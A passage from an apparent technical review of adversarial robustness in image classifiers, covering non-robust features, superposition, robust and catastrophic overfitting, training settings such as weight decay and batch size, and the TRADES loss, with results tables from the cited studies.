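Many of the proofs about standard accuracy assume that some patterns predict the label but don't survive an attack, like the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real image datasets contain such patterns and whether ordinary networks rely on them. In their framework a *feature* is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if its correlation with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, is positive. It is robustly useful if

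$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is positive too, where the adversary picks the worst allowed change $\delta$ for each input. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer one kind to the other, since it rewards whatever predicts the label.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

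Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues let an adversarially trained network pick out the robust ones. They treated the activations of its second-to-last layer, which its final linear classifier reads, as the features it uses. They then built a new training set from CIFAR-10:

1. Adversarially train a network with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, record the network's second-to-last-layer activations.
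3. Take another training image at random, whatever its class, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps until its activations nearly match the recorded ones.
4. Give the result the label of the image from step 2.

Any pattern that the robust network ignores should come from the random starting image, so it carries no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these images without an adversary and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they rebuilt the images from a standard network's features.

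| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the training images contain mostly robust features. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps made little difference to the 48.2% accuracy under attack. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images don't merely encode one network's weights.

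The new network still lacks much of the robustness, and Ilyas and colleagues measured two sources of the loss. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.3% on the rebuilt training images, 62.5% on similarly rebuilt test images, and 48.3% on the original test images. About 15 points of the drop are a robust generalization gap, and the other 14 come from the difference between rebuilt and real photographs. So a gap remains even when the training set has few non-robust features.

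Most of the ten-point loss in standard accuracy probably comes from rebuilding the images rather than from removing non-robust features. Standard accuracy still falls by 7.6 points with images rebuilt from the standard network, which keep those features.

### Perturbed images with the attacker's label

A second training set isolates the non-robust features instead:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
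2. Choose a target class for each image, either at random or by taking the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Perturb the image within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 (on CIFAR-10) to make the network assign it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.

Nearly all the random labels and all the shifted ones look wrong to a person. In the shifted version, every image labelled "deer" shows a cat. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these images and tested them on unmodified, correctly labelled photographs.

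| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that learned only the visible content of the shifted CIFAR-10 images would classify every cat as a deer, and its accuracy on the real test set would be close to zero. With random labels, visible content would be nearly useless and accuracy would be around 10%. The networks did far better, although the test photographs contain no perturbations. The perturbations that cause a cat to be classified as a deer must contain patterns that also occur in photographs of real deer.

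The result implies that non-robust features help standard generalization, because they predict the labels of new, unmodified images. A network that gives them up loses usable information. The networks also reached 55% accuracy (random labels) and 44% (shifted labels) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so these features are unlikely to be specific to the usual test images.

The experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy a network loses without non-robust features, because robust features may predict many of the same labels. The adversarially trained network in the earlier table was 4.4 points less accurate than the ordinary one, and some of that gap may come from the difficulty of robust training. At this budget, non-robust features probably add no more than a few points of accuracy to what the robust ones provide.

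Shared non-robust features could also explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set, whose perturbations were made using a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from that set.

### Objections and replies

In a 2019 discussion of the paper in the journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation towards a random target might also slightly strengthen the target's robust features, and that a network could learn from them. He found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy. A control in the paper also suggests some leakage. When the perturbations came from a robust network, which should provide few non-robust features, training on random labels still gave 25.2% accuracy.

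The experiment with shifted labels addresses this objection better, because the visible content predicts the wrong class and a little leakage would have to outweigh it. When the perturbations came from a robust network, training on shifted labels gave 5.8% accuracy on the real labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so the trained network had mostly learned the visible content. When the perturbations came from a standard network, accuracy was 43.7% on the real labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones.

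Goh also objects to the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Suppose a robust feature is added to a noise pattern that is unrelated to the label but easy for an adversary to change. The sum meets the definition because it still correlates with the label and the adversary can reverse that correlation. Yet it contains no information about the label beyond what the robust feature provides. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that such sums can't explain their results. An attack on such a sum would change only the noise, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn nothing that applies to real ones.

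Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and training a new network on them doesn't help it classify real images. He concluded that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they never excluded other causes, and that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use. They also argued that the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer supports their explanation of why others do. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of a network's vulnerability comes from useful features.

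It is also unclear how alien the features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images.

### Accuracy on other tasks

A feature that helps on one test set needn't help elsewhere. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, reused ImageNet networks for other image classification tasks. They either trained a new final layer on top of a frozen network or continued training the whole network on the new task. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate on the new tasks than their standard counterparts. (This is transfer of a network to new tasks, not transfer to unseen perturbations.)

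The standard accuracy lost in robust training is therefore partly specific to the original dataset. One plausible reason is that some non-robust features predict ImageNet's labels well but help little with other labels, while the features that remain after adversarial training are more general. The comparison measures only standard accuracy on the new tasks, so it doesn't show whether the networks stay robust there.

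### Superposition in toy models

Non-robust features are patterns in the data. A newer explanation concerns how a network stores features. Interpretability researchers often model each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, reading feature $j$ from the activations $h$ gives

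$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An ordinary input that activates two of them at strength 1 adds 0.2 to the first feature's reading, which the network can cancel with a threshold. An adversary who activates all 50 at strength 0.14 adds 0.7, even though this change has Euclidean length 1 and is shorter than the ordinary input.

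Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network's features overlap in its internal representation, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Superposition would also explain the loss of standard accuracy, because a network that reduces the overlap has room for fewer features.

They tested the idea in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Its weights show directly how many features it stores per hidden unit. Gorton and Lewis tested the effect in both directions:

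- **From superposition to vulnerability.** They trained 30 models on inputs with between 10% and 100% of the features active. When fewer features are active, the model stores more of them, and the models became more vulnerable as superposition grew. There was one dip, where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- **From robustness to superposition.** They adversarially trained models on the same range of inputs. These models stored fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary models trained on the same data. In one pair that they compared closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference.

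Changing how many features are active also changes the inputs, which makes the models harder to compare. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) varied the number of classes and hidden units instead. Their toy network must identify the class with the most evidence in the input. The correct answer can be recomputed after every attack, so a successful attack always causes a real mistake. The table shows robust accuracy.

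| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the network had as many hidden units as classes. The overlaps between features also closely predicted the direction of the attacks, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When correlations in the data made different networks arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% for uncorrelated data. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

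Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with non-robust features, using Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction model. He multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the 70 weaker features non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 in all four settings, while ordinary training kept all 100 features in two of the settings.

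The setup nearly guarantees this outcome, because the adversary can overwhelm any weak feature. The attack budget is 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 to 1.4 in these settings, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The task also has no labels, so the result can't show that the dropped features would have helped classification.

### Superposition in image networks

Gorton and Lewis could not control the amount of superposition in real networks, so they tested only whether robustness affects superposition. They used ResNet-18 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The true features of these networks are unknown, so they trained *sparse autoencoders*, which reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders reconstructed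 the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But a robust network's activations might instead vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much.

They also found that a multi-step attack raised the number of active dictionary directions in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. This is consistent with the attack working through many overlapping features. However, they trained the autoencoders on ordinary activations, so any unfamiliar input might activate more directions, even if it isn't adversarial.

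Stevinson and colleagues manipulated superposition in image classifiers, but only at the final layer. They placed a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and varied its width. When this layer had two units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16.

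Increasing the width from two units to ten raised standard accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but robust accuracy only rose from 11.5% to 13.8% at a budget of 2/255. Stevinson and colleagues argue that low capacity therefore can't explain the vulnerability. But the same results are also evidence against superposition in the final layer as the main cause, since removing most of the overlap made the networks barely more robust. Under attack, the ten-unit networks still correctly classified 15% of the images they had classified correctly before, compared with 20% for the two-unit networks. Overlap in earlier layers might still matter, since the experiment didn't change those layers.

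Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether robust training always reduces superposition. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated the share $p_i$ of total activation that belongs to each dictionary direction. The number of effective features is then

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

and dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Four directions with equal shares count as four features. If one has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2.

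Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features on simple two-class tasks, but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. It also reduced the number in small networks and increased it in large ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold. In a version of the network a quarter as wide, the late layers showed no such gain.

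This contradicts the idea that a network has to reduce superposition to become robust. It may still be compatible with the results of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes and so had much less capacity to spare. The two groups also used different measures, and Bereska and colleagues warn that theirs is better for comparing networks than for counting features. They leave the causal link between superposition and robustness open, but suggest that a network may need ample capacity to become robust without losing other abilities. If so, the loss of standard accuracy would depend on the size of the network.

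### Features shared between classes

Features also differ in how many classes share them. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help to tell a car from a frog but not from a truck. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much a network relies on such *cross-class features*. For each class, they calculated how much every feature in the second-to-last layer contributes to that class's score on attacked test images. They then measured how similar these contributions are between every two classes and added up the positive similarities. With ten classes, the total is at most 90.

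During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this score rose until robust test accuracy peaked and then fell.

| Stage of training | Similarity score | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10th pass through the data | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust point | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| End | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the fall to the training labels. Each label assigns an image to only one class, so the loss on a car image increases when wheels raise the score for "truck". Early in training, wheels help more than they hurt. Later, the network can lower its training loss further by ignoring them and relying on details found only in cars, as well as by memorizing examples. It then has fewer other features to use when an adversary attacks those details in a new image.

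They proved a version of this for three classes and a linear classifier. Above a certain perturbation budget, adversarial training gives the shared features zero weight, although a positive weight would make the classifier more likely to answer correctly under attack. Labels that give some probability to other classes raise that threshold. In their experiments, a network trained on another network's output probabilities kept its shared features and lost little robust accuracy late in training.

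The evidence is mostly correlational, because Wei and colleagues didn't add or remove shared features while keeping everything else fixed. The score also doesn't reliably track robust accuracy over the whole of training. At the end of training, the score was about half its value at the tenth pass, but robust accuracy was nearly six points higher.

Standard networks scored lower than adversarially trained networks usually do, though Wei and colleagues tested the standard networks on unmodified images. Standard networks may therefore rely less on shared features. If so, robust and standard networks differ both in which robust features they use and in whether they use non-robust ones.

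### Explanation or redescription

The relabelling experiment adds evidence for the claim that robust training lowers standard accuracy because it removes non-robust features. Without such evidence, the claim risks being circular, since non-robust features are defined as features that predict labels and fail under attack. The new networks learned something useful about real photographs, which they could not have done if adversarial perturbations contained only flaws of one network. The experiment therefore explains why an ordinary network gains accuracy from patterns that make it vulnerable.

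It doesn't explain how large the loss of standard accuracy should be, or whether there has to be one. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes and found that adversarial training learns the right class means but overestimates the noise. For small budgets, a feature with variance $s$ is treated as if its variance were

$$\frac{s}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}},$$

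where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. At $1/\lambda=0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. A classifier divides each feature's mean by its variance to get the weight, so the low-noise feature loses over 90% of its weight and the other only 16%. This costs standard accuracy, much as in Kumano's analysis. But they also give an example in which adversarial training drops a non-robust feature and ends up with a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Whether accuracy falls depends on how well the robust features work alone, and none of these experiments measured that on real images independently of robust training.

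Non-robust features could also contribute to the robust generalization gap. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a network that discards these features learns less from each example, so it should need more examples, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for their Gaussian model. This link between the two accuracies is plausible, but Ilyas and colleagues didn't test it by varying the amount of data.

Superposition offers a more detailed mechanism. In toy models, changing how much features overlap changes robustness, which is the most important test of the explanation. In image classifiers, superposition has so far explained the form of attacks better than how often they succeed. The work on cross-class features describes how a network changes as its robust accuracy falls, but does not show that this change causes the fall.

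*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* accepts that non-robust features are more than overfitting and calls in its subtitle for a theory of artifacts in deep learning. To explain the link between robust and standard accuracy, such a theory would have to identify the features in a dataset before anyone trains a robust network on it. Researchers could then predict how much standard accuracy the network would lose and check the prediction.

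## How training length, learning rate and regularization change both accuracies

Robust test accuracy can peak partway through adversarial training and then fall, as it did in the networks of Wei and colleagues. Rice and colleagues measured the size of this drop, called robust overfitting, in a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD at 8/255 for 200 passes through the training set. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten after 100 passes and again after 150.

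Robust test error was lowest, at 43.2%, just after the first of these drops. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although robust error on the training images kept falling. Over the same period, standard test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Someone who watched only standard accuracy would have kept training and lost 8.2 points of robust accuracy to gain half a point of standard accuracy.

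The same thing happened on every dataset they tried, by very different amounts.

| Dataset and budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Change in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | −0.2 |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 25.2% | 26.4% | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 28.4% | 31.1% | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | −1.4 |
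| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 56.8% | 62.5% | +2.4 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | +13.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 63.0% | 94.8% | +23.1 |

The ImageNet rows are approximate. Rice and colleagues continued training networks that another group had released, and the test errors changed by many percentage points from one pass to the next. The paper also gives three different values for the ImageNet $\ell_2$ budget, and the largest, 3, fits the attack settings best. Still, these are the only rows in which standard accuracy falls sharply along with robust accuracy, so the pattern on CIFAR-10 doesn't hold in every setting.

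Rice and colleagues tried schedules that lowered the learning rate gradually, and robust error still rose late in training, so the sudden drop in the rate isn't what causes the overfitting. On SVHN, where they started with a rate of 0.01, robust error began to rise before any drop. A low learning rate seems to help at first and then let the network fit details of the training images. None of the gradual schedules reached as low an error as the sudden drop did. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, the lowest robust error ranged from 46.0% to 51.0% depending on the rates before and after the drop.

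### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, which means keeping the weights from the most robust point in training. Choosing that point on the test set leaks information about the test images, so Rice and colleagues also chose it using 1,000 images held out from the training set. This gave ResNet-18 a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose it on the test set.

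Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, over plain adversarial training came from early stopping. Many people saw its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 as a large improvement, but the published code stops training one epoch after the learning rate drops. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack.

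Other standard remedies for overfitting helped less than early stopping, and combining them with it added almost nothing. At the end of training, ResNet-18 had a robust error of 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, and 49.1% with mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Penalties on the size of the weights left the error at 53% or more. Extra data was the exception, as the best checkpoint reached a robust error of 40.2% with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

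### Double descent

*Double descent* is a pattern in which test error falls as networks get larger, rises near the size at which a network can only just fit its training data, and then falls again at larger sizes. Researchers often use it to explain why very large networks rarely overfit in ordinary training. Longer training also lets a network fit more complicated functions, so one might expect it to eventually lower test error too.

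Rice and colleagues adversarially trained wide residual networks of many widths and found double descent in robust test error. The largest networks were the most robust, both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training. But at every width, the final network was clearly less robust than the best checkpoint. Because making the network larger helps while training it longer hurts, width and training length can't be interchangeable ways of adding complexity, and double descent doesn't explain robust overfitting.

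### Catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with *catastrophic overfitting*, a failure of *single-step* adversarial training. Single-step training uses less compute because it replaces the inner PGD attack with one gradient step, like the one in the panda example, usually from a random starting point. A network trained this way can suddenly lose its robustness partway through training (Andriushchenko, 2024, *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning*).

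In one single-step training run in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025), with a perturbation budget of 16/255, robustness against PGD collapsed in the ninth pass through the training data. Some single-step attacks on the training images fail to mislead the network, and Lin found that training on these failed attacks distorts the decision boundary, which makes more attacks fail. The network ends up relying on what Lin calls pseudo-robust shortcuts, which defeat single-step attacks without making the network robust. Lin prevented the collapse by suppressing the failed attacks or by perturbing the weights during training to disrupt the shortcuts.

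Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by running PGD on the training images. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails on these images too, because it has only learned to resist the weak attack. After robust overfitting, it still does well on the training images under the attack it was trained on, and its robust accuracy falls only on new images. When robust test error is split into training error and generalization gap, catastrophic overfitting mostly raises the training error, which the weak attack fails to detect, while robust overfitting widens the gap.

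A network can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still show robust overfitting, in which robust error rises late in training. In single-step training on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues saw catastrophic overfitting with a step size of 10/255. A step size of 7/255 prevented it, but robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% late in training. A run of only 50 passes through the training data, with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero, avoided both problems and ended with a robust error of 53.2%.

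### Weight decay, batch size and other settings

Few people had checked how much the ordinary settings of a training run matter for robustness before *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020). The paper listed the settings behind 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. These methods used 30 to 300 training passes and batch sizes (the number of images per weight update) of 32 to 256. They also used three different values of *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

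They then changed one setting at a time, starting from default settings close to those of Rice and colleagues. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by ten-step PGD. WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network.

| Change from the default | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 | WRN-34-10 | 86.1% → 85.9% | 56.6% → 49.5% |
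| Batch size from 128 to 512 | WRN-34-10 | 86.1% → 86.3% | 56.6% → 50.2% |
| Batch size from 128 to 512, learning rate × 4 | WRN-34-10 | 86.1% → 86.5% | 56.6% → 55.5% |
| Batch size from 128 to 64 | WRN-34-10 | 86.1% → 84.2% | 56.6% → 54.7% |
| Optimizer from SGD to Adam | ResNet-18 | 82.5% → 83.2% | 53.6% → 48.9% |
| Optimizer from SGD to AdamW | ResNet-18 | 82.5% → 81.7% | 53.6% → 46.6% |
| Label smoothing from 0 to 0.2 | WRN-34-10 | 86.1% → 86.1% | 56.6% → 57.3% |
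| Batch normalization from train to eval mode | WRN-34-10 | 86.1% → 87.4% | 56.6% → 56.0% |
| PGD stopped early during training | ResNet-18 | 82.5% → 86.6% | 53.6% → 53.2% |

Weight decay has the most striking effect. Both values in the first row are common in published work, but the change lowers robust accuracy by 7.1 points (5.8 under AutoAttack) and standard accuracy by only 0.2 points. With the usual momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the larger value alone would shrink the weights by about 18% in each pass through the data, and the smaller one by about 4%.

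Networks with less weight decay learned faster at first and began to overfit earlier. Pang and colleagues reported every network at its most robust checkpoint, which should remove most of the damage from late overfitting. For the smaller weight decay values, they also moved the drop in the learning rate from pass 100 to pass 40, just before overfitting began. Standard accuracy then matched the result with the default weight decay, but robust accuracy was still lower, so weight decay does more than delay overfitting.

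This is consistent with the finding of Rice and colleagues that penalties on the weights help little, because the two papers tested different values. An $\ell_2$ penalty is equivalent to weight decay in this setting. Rice and colleagues started at 0.0005 and tried values ten or more times larger, while Pang and colleagues looked mainly at smaller ones. The default of 0.0005 was already a good choice, and many earlier papers had used less.

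The effect of batch size depends on the learning rate. A batch of 512 gives a quarter as many updates per pass as a batch of 128, and averaging over more images makes each update less noisy. With the learning rate fixed, the larger batch gained 0.2 points of standard accuracy and lost 6.4 points of robust accuracy. Multiplying the learning rate by four restored 5.3 points of the lost robust accuracy. Most of the apparent effect of batch size therefore comes from the ratio between learning rate and batch size. A batch of 64 lowered both accuracies, and halving the learning rate restored more of the standard accuracy than of the robust accuracy.

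SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses one learning rate for all weights, while Adam adapts the step for each weight. Pang and colleagues found that Adam gave slightly higher standard accuracy than SGD but lowered robust accuracy by almost five points. AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the adapted step, lowered both accuracies. They ran Adam and AdamW with an initial learning rate of 0.0001, so a better rate might have narrowed the difference.

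*Label smoothing* moves part of the probability in each training label from the correct class to the others. It raised robust accuracy by up to about one point and hardly changed standard accuracy. The gain held under AutoAttack, whereas weaker attacks can overstate robustness because label smoothing can hide gradients from them.

Batch normalization rescales a layer's activations by their mean and variance. In train mode the network computes these from the current batch, and in eval mode it uses running averages from earlier batches. If the network stays in train mode while the attacks are being crafted, every half-finished attack also enters those averages. Switching to eval mode for this step raised standard accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on all six architectures that Pang and colleagues tried, and AutoAttack accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points either way. Few other settings improved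 one accuracy while barely lowering the other.

Training on weaker attacks, shown in the last row of the table, raised standard accuracy by four points but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 46.0%. Robust accuracy fell by less than half a point under ten-step PGD, which was too weak to show most of the loss.

### The TRADES loss

Settings such as weight decay affect the balance between the two accuracies indirectly. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to control it directly, starting from their split of robust error into standard error and boundary error. In the form that most later papers use, the loss is

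$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how much the network's output probabilities change between the original image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. The first term asks for the right label on the unmodified image. The second asks for a stable output around it, whatever the label is, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight $\beta$ sets how much stability counts. Zhang and colleagues wrote it as $1/\lambda$, with $\lambda$ inside the second loss.

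"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the two extremes with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate every $\epsilon$ units. A classifier that follows the labels has no standard error, but an adversary can push every input into a neighbouring stretch with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% error with or without an attack. The TRADES loss favours the first classifier as $\beta$ approaches zero and the second as $\beta$ grows without limit.

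Plain adversarial training can have a similar dial. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, write a general loss that amounts to

$$(1-\beta)\,L(f(x),y)+\beta\,L(f(x'),y).$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives ordinary training, and $\beta=1$ gives plain adversarial training. At $\beta=1/2$, unmodified and attacked images count equally. Replacing the difference between the two losses with a measure of how much the outputs differ gives TRADES.

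Changing $\beta$ in TRADES doesn't always trade one accuracy for the other. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wang, Mo and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES at $\beta=1$ had higher standard accuracy than one trained with plain adversarial training (87.9% compared with 84.3%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (40.3% compared with 44.4%). On a wide residual network, the two methods had almost the same standard accuracy, about 87%, but TRADES had 3.7 points more robust accuracy. Weight decay also affects both accuracies. When Pang and colleagues raised the weight decay of TRADES from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on a larger network and changed nothing else, standard accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.4% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.6% to 54.4%.

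### Memorization and unsuitable labels

In most explanations of robust overfitting, the network memorizes its training images late in training. Lin argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve memorizing particular training patterns, which worsens generalization, and proposes one remedy for all three. This argument is compatible with Lee and Chung's theory of robustly unlearnable images, but it doesn't explain why memorization does so much more harm under attack than in ordinary training, where networks also fit their training sets completely.

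Label noise may be part of the answer. Adversarial training gives each attacked image the label of the original, even when that label no longer fits, as with about a tenth of the attacked CIFAR-10 images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. A network can fit such images only by memorizing them, which may then distort its decisions on new images. This would explain why softer labels help, both when Pang and colleagues smoothed the labels and when Wei and colleagues trained on another network's output probabilities. It could also explain why robust error on SVHN and CIFAR-10 rose much less with the $\ell_2$ budget, if attacks within that budget leave fewer images with labels that no longer fit. On ImageNet, however, the rise was larger with the $\ell_2$ budget, though those two runs are the least reliable.

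### Flat minima and weight averaging

Another explanation looks at the loss as a function of the weights. The *sharpness* of a trained network with weights $w$ is how much its training loss can rise when someone changes the weights slightly:

$$S(w)=\max_{\|\nu\|\le\rho}L(w+\nu)-L(w).$$

A network is in a *flat minimum* if its loss barely rises when its weights change slightly. The loss on new data differs a little from the loss on training data, so a network in a flat minimum should still have a low loss on new data.

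*Adversarial weight perturbation* turns this into a training method. It attacks the images as usual, then looks for the small change to the weights that most raises the loss on those images. It computes the update at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. Training the network to do well under both kinds of change at once makes exact memorization harder.

Weight averaging is cheaper. Alongside the network, the trainer keeps a running average of its weights, for example

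$$\bar w\leftarrow0.999\,\bar w+0.001\,w$$

after each update, and uses the average for prediction. With this constant the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about two and a half passes through CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. It smooths out the noise in single updates and often ends up in a flatter region.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists results for weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation on CIFAR-10, with a variant of ResNet-18. Weight averaging had 83.5% standard accuracy and 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial weight perturbation had 81.1% and 50.1%, which is 2.4 points lower in standard accuracy and 0.2 points higher in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, weight averaging had higher standard and robust accuracy. Small differences are unreliable because the numbers come from several papers with different settings, but they provide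 no evidence that searching directly for flatness, as adversarial weight perturbation does, works better than averaging.

It is doubtful that flatness itself is what helps. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested the link between sharpness and standard accuracy in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. The plain definition of sharpness is flawed because, in many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes the measured sharpness without changing any output. The study therefore used *adaptive* sharpness, which scales the allowed change in each weight to that weight's size.

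Even with this measure, sharpness predicted generalization poorly. Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across the experiments, sharpness tended to correlate with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings could correlate with better or worse generalization depending on the setup. In several cases, sharper networks did better on images from a shifted distribution.

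*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) found something similar using a different measure of sharpness, the average size of the gradient. Among networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, flatter ones had lower test error. This relationship did not hold across checkpoints, where networks with similar test error differed in sharpness by almost a factor of two.

These studies measured standard rather than robust accuracy, but they suggest how the evidence on robust overfitting could be misleading. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) cites earlier findings that sharpness rises as the learning rate falls, and that it falls as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rises. Robust overfitting usually begins after the learning rate drops, when we would expect sharpness to rise anyway. So if a network gets sharper and less robust at the same time, that doesn't show that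 one caused the other. The batch size experiment has the same weakness, since a larger batch at a fixed learning rate changes the number of updates as well as the sharpness. Weight perturbation is better evidence because it changes sharpness directly, though it may also work by slowing memorization.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026 that aim to raise both accuracies

The method in *Generalist++* avoids a single compromise loss. In its basic version, two networks with the same architecture train side by side:

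1. One trains on unmodified images and the other on attacked images, each with its own learning rate and weight decay.
2. After every update, a third network's weights move slightly towards a weighted average of the two.
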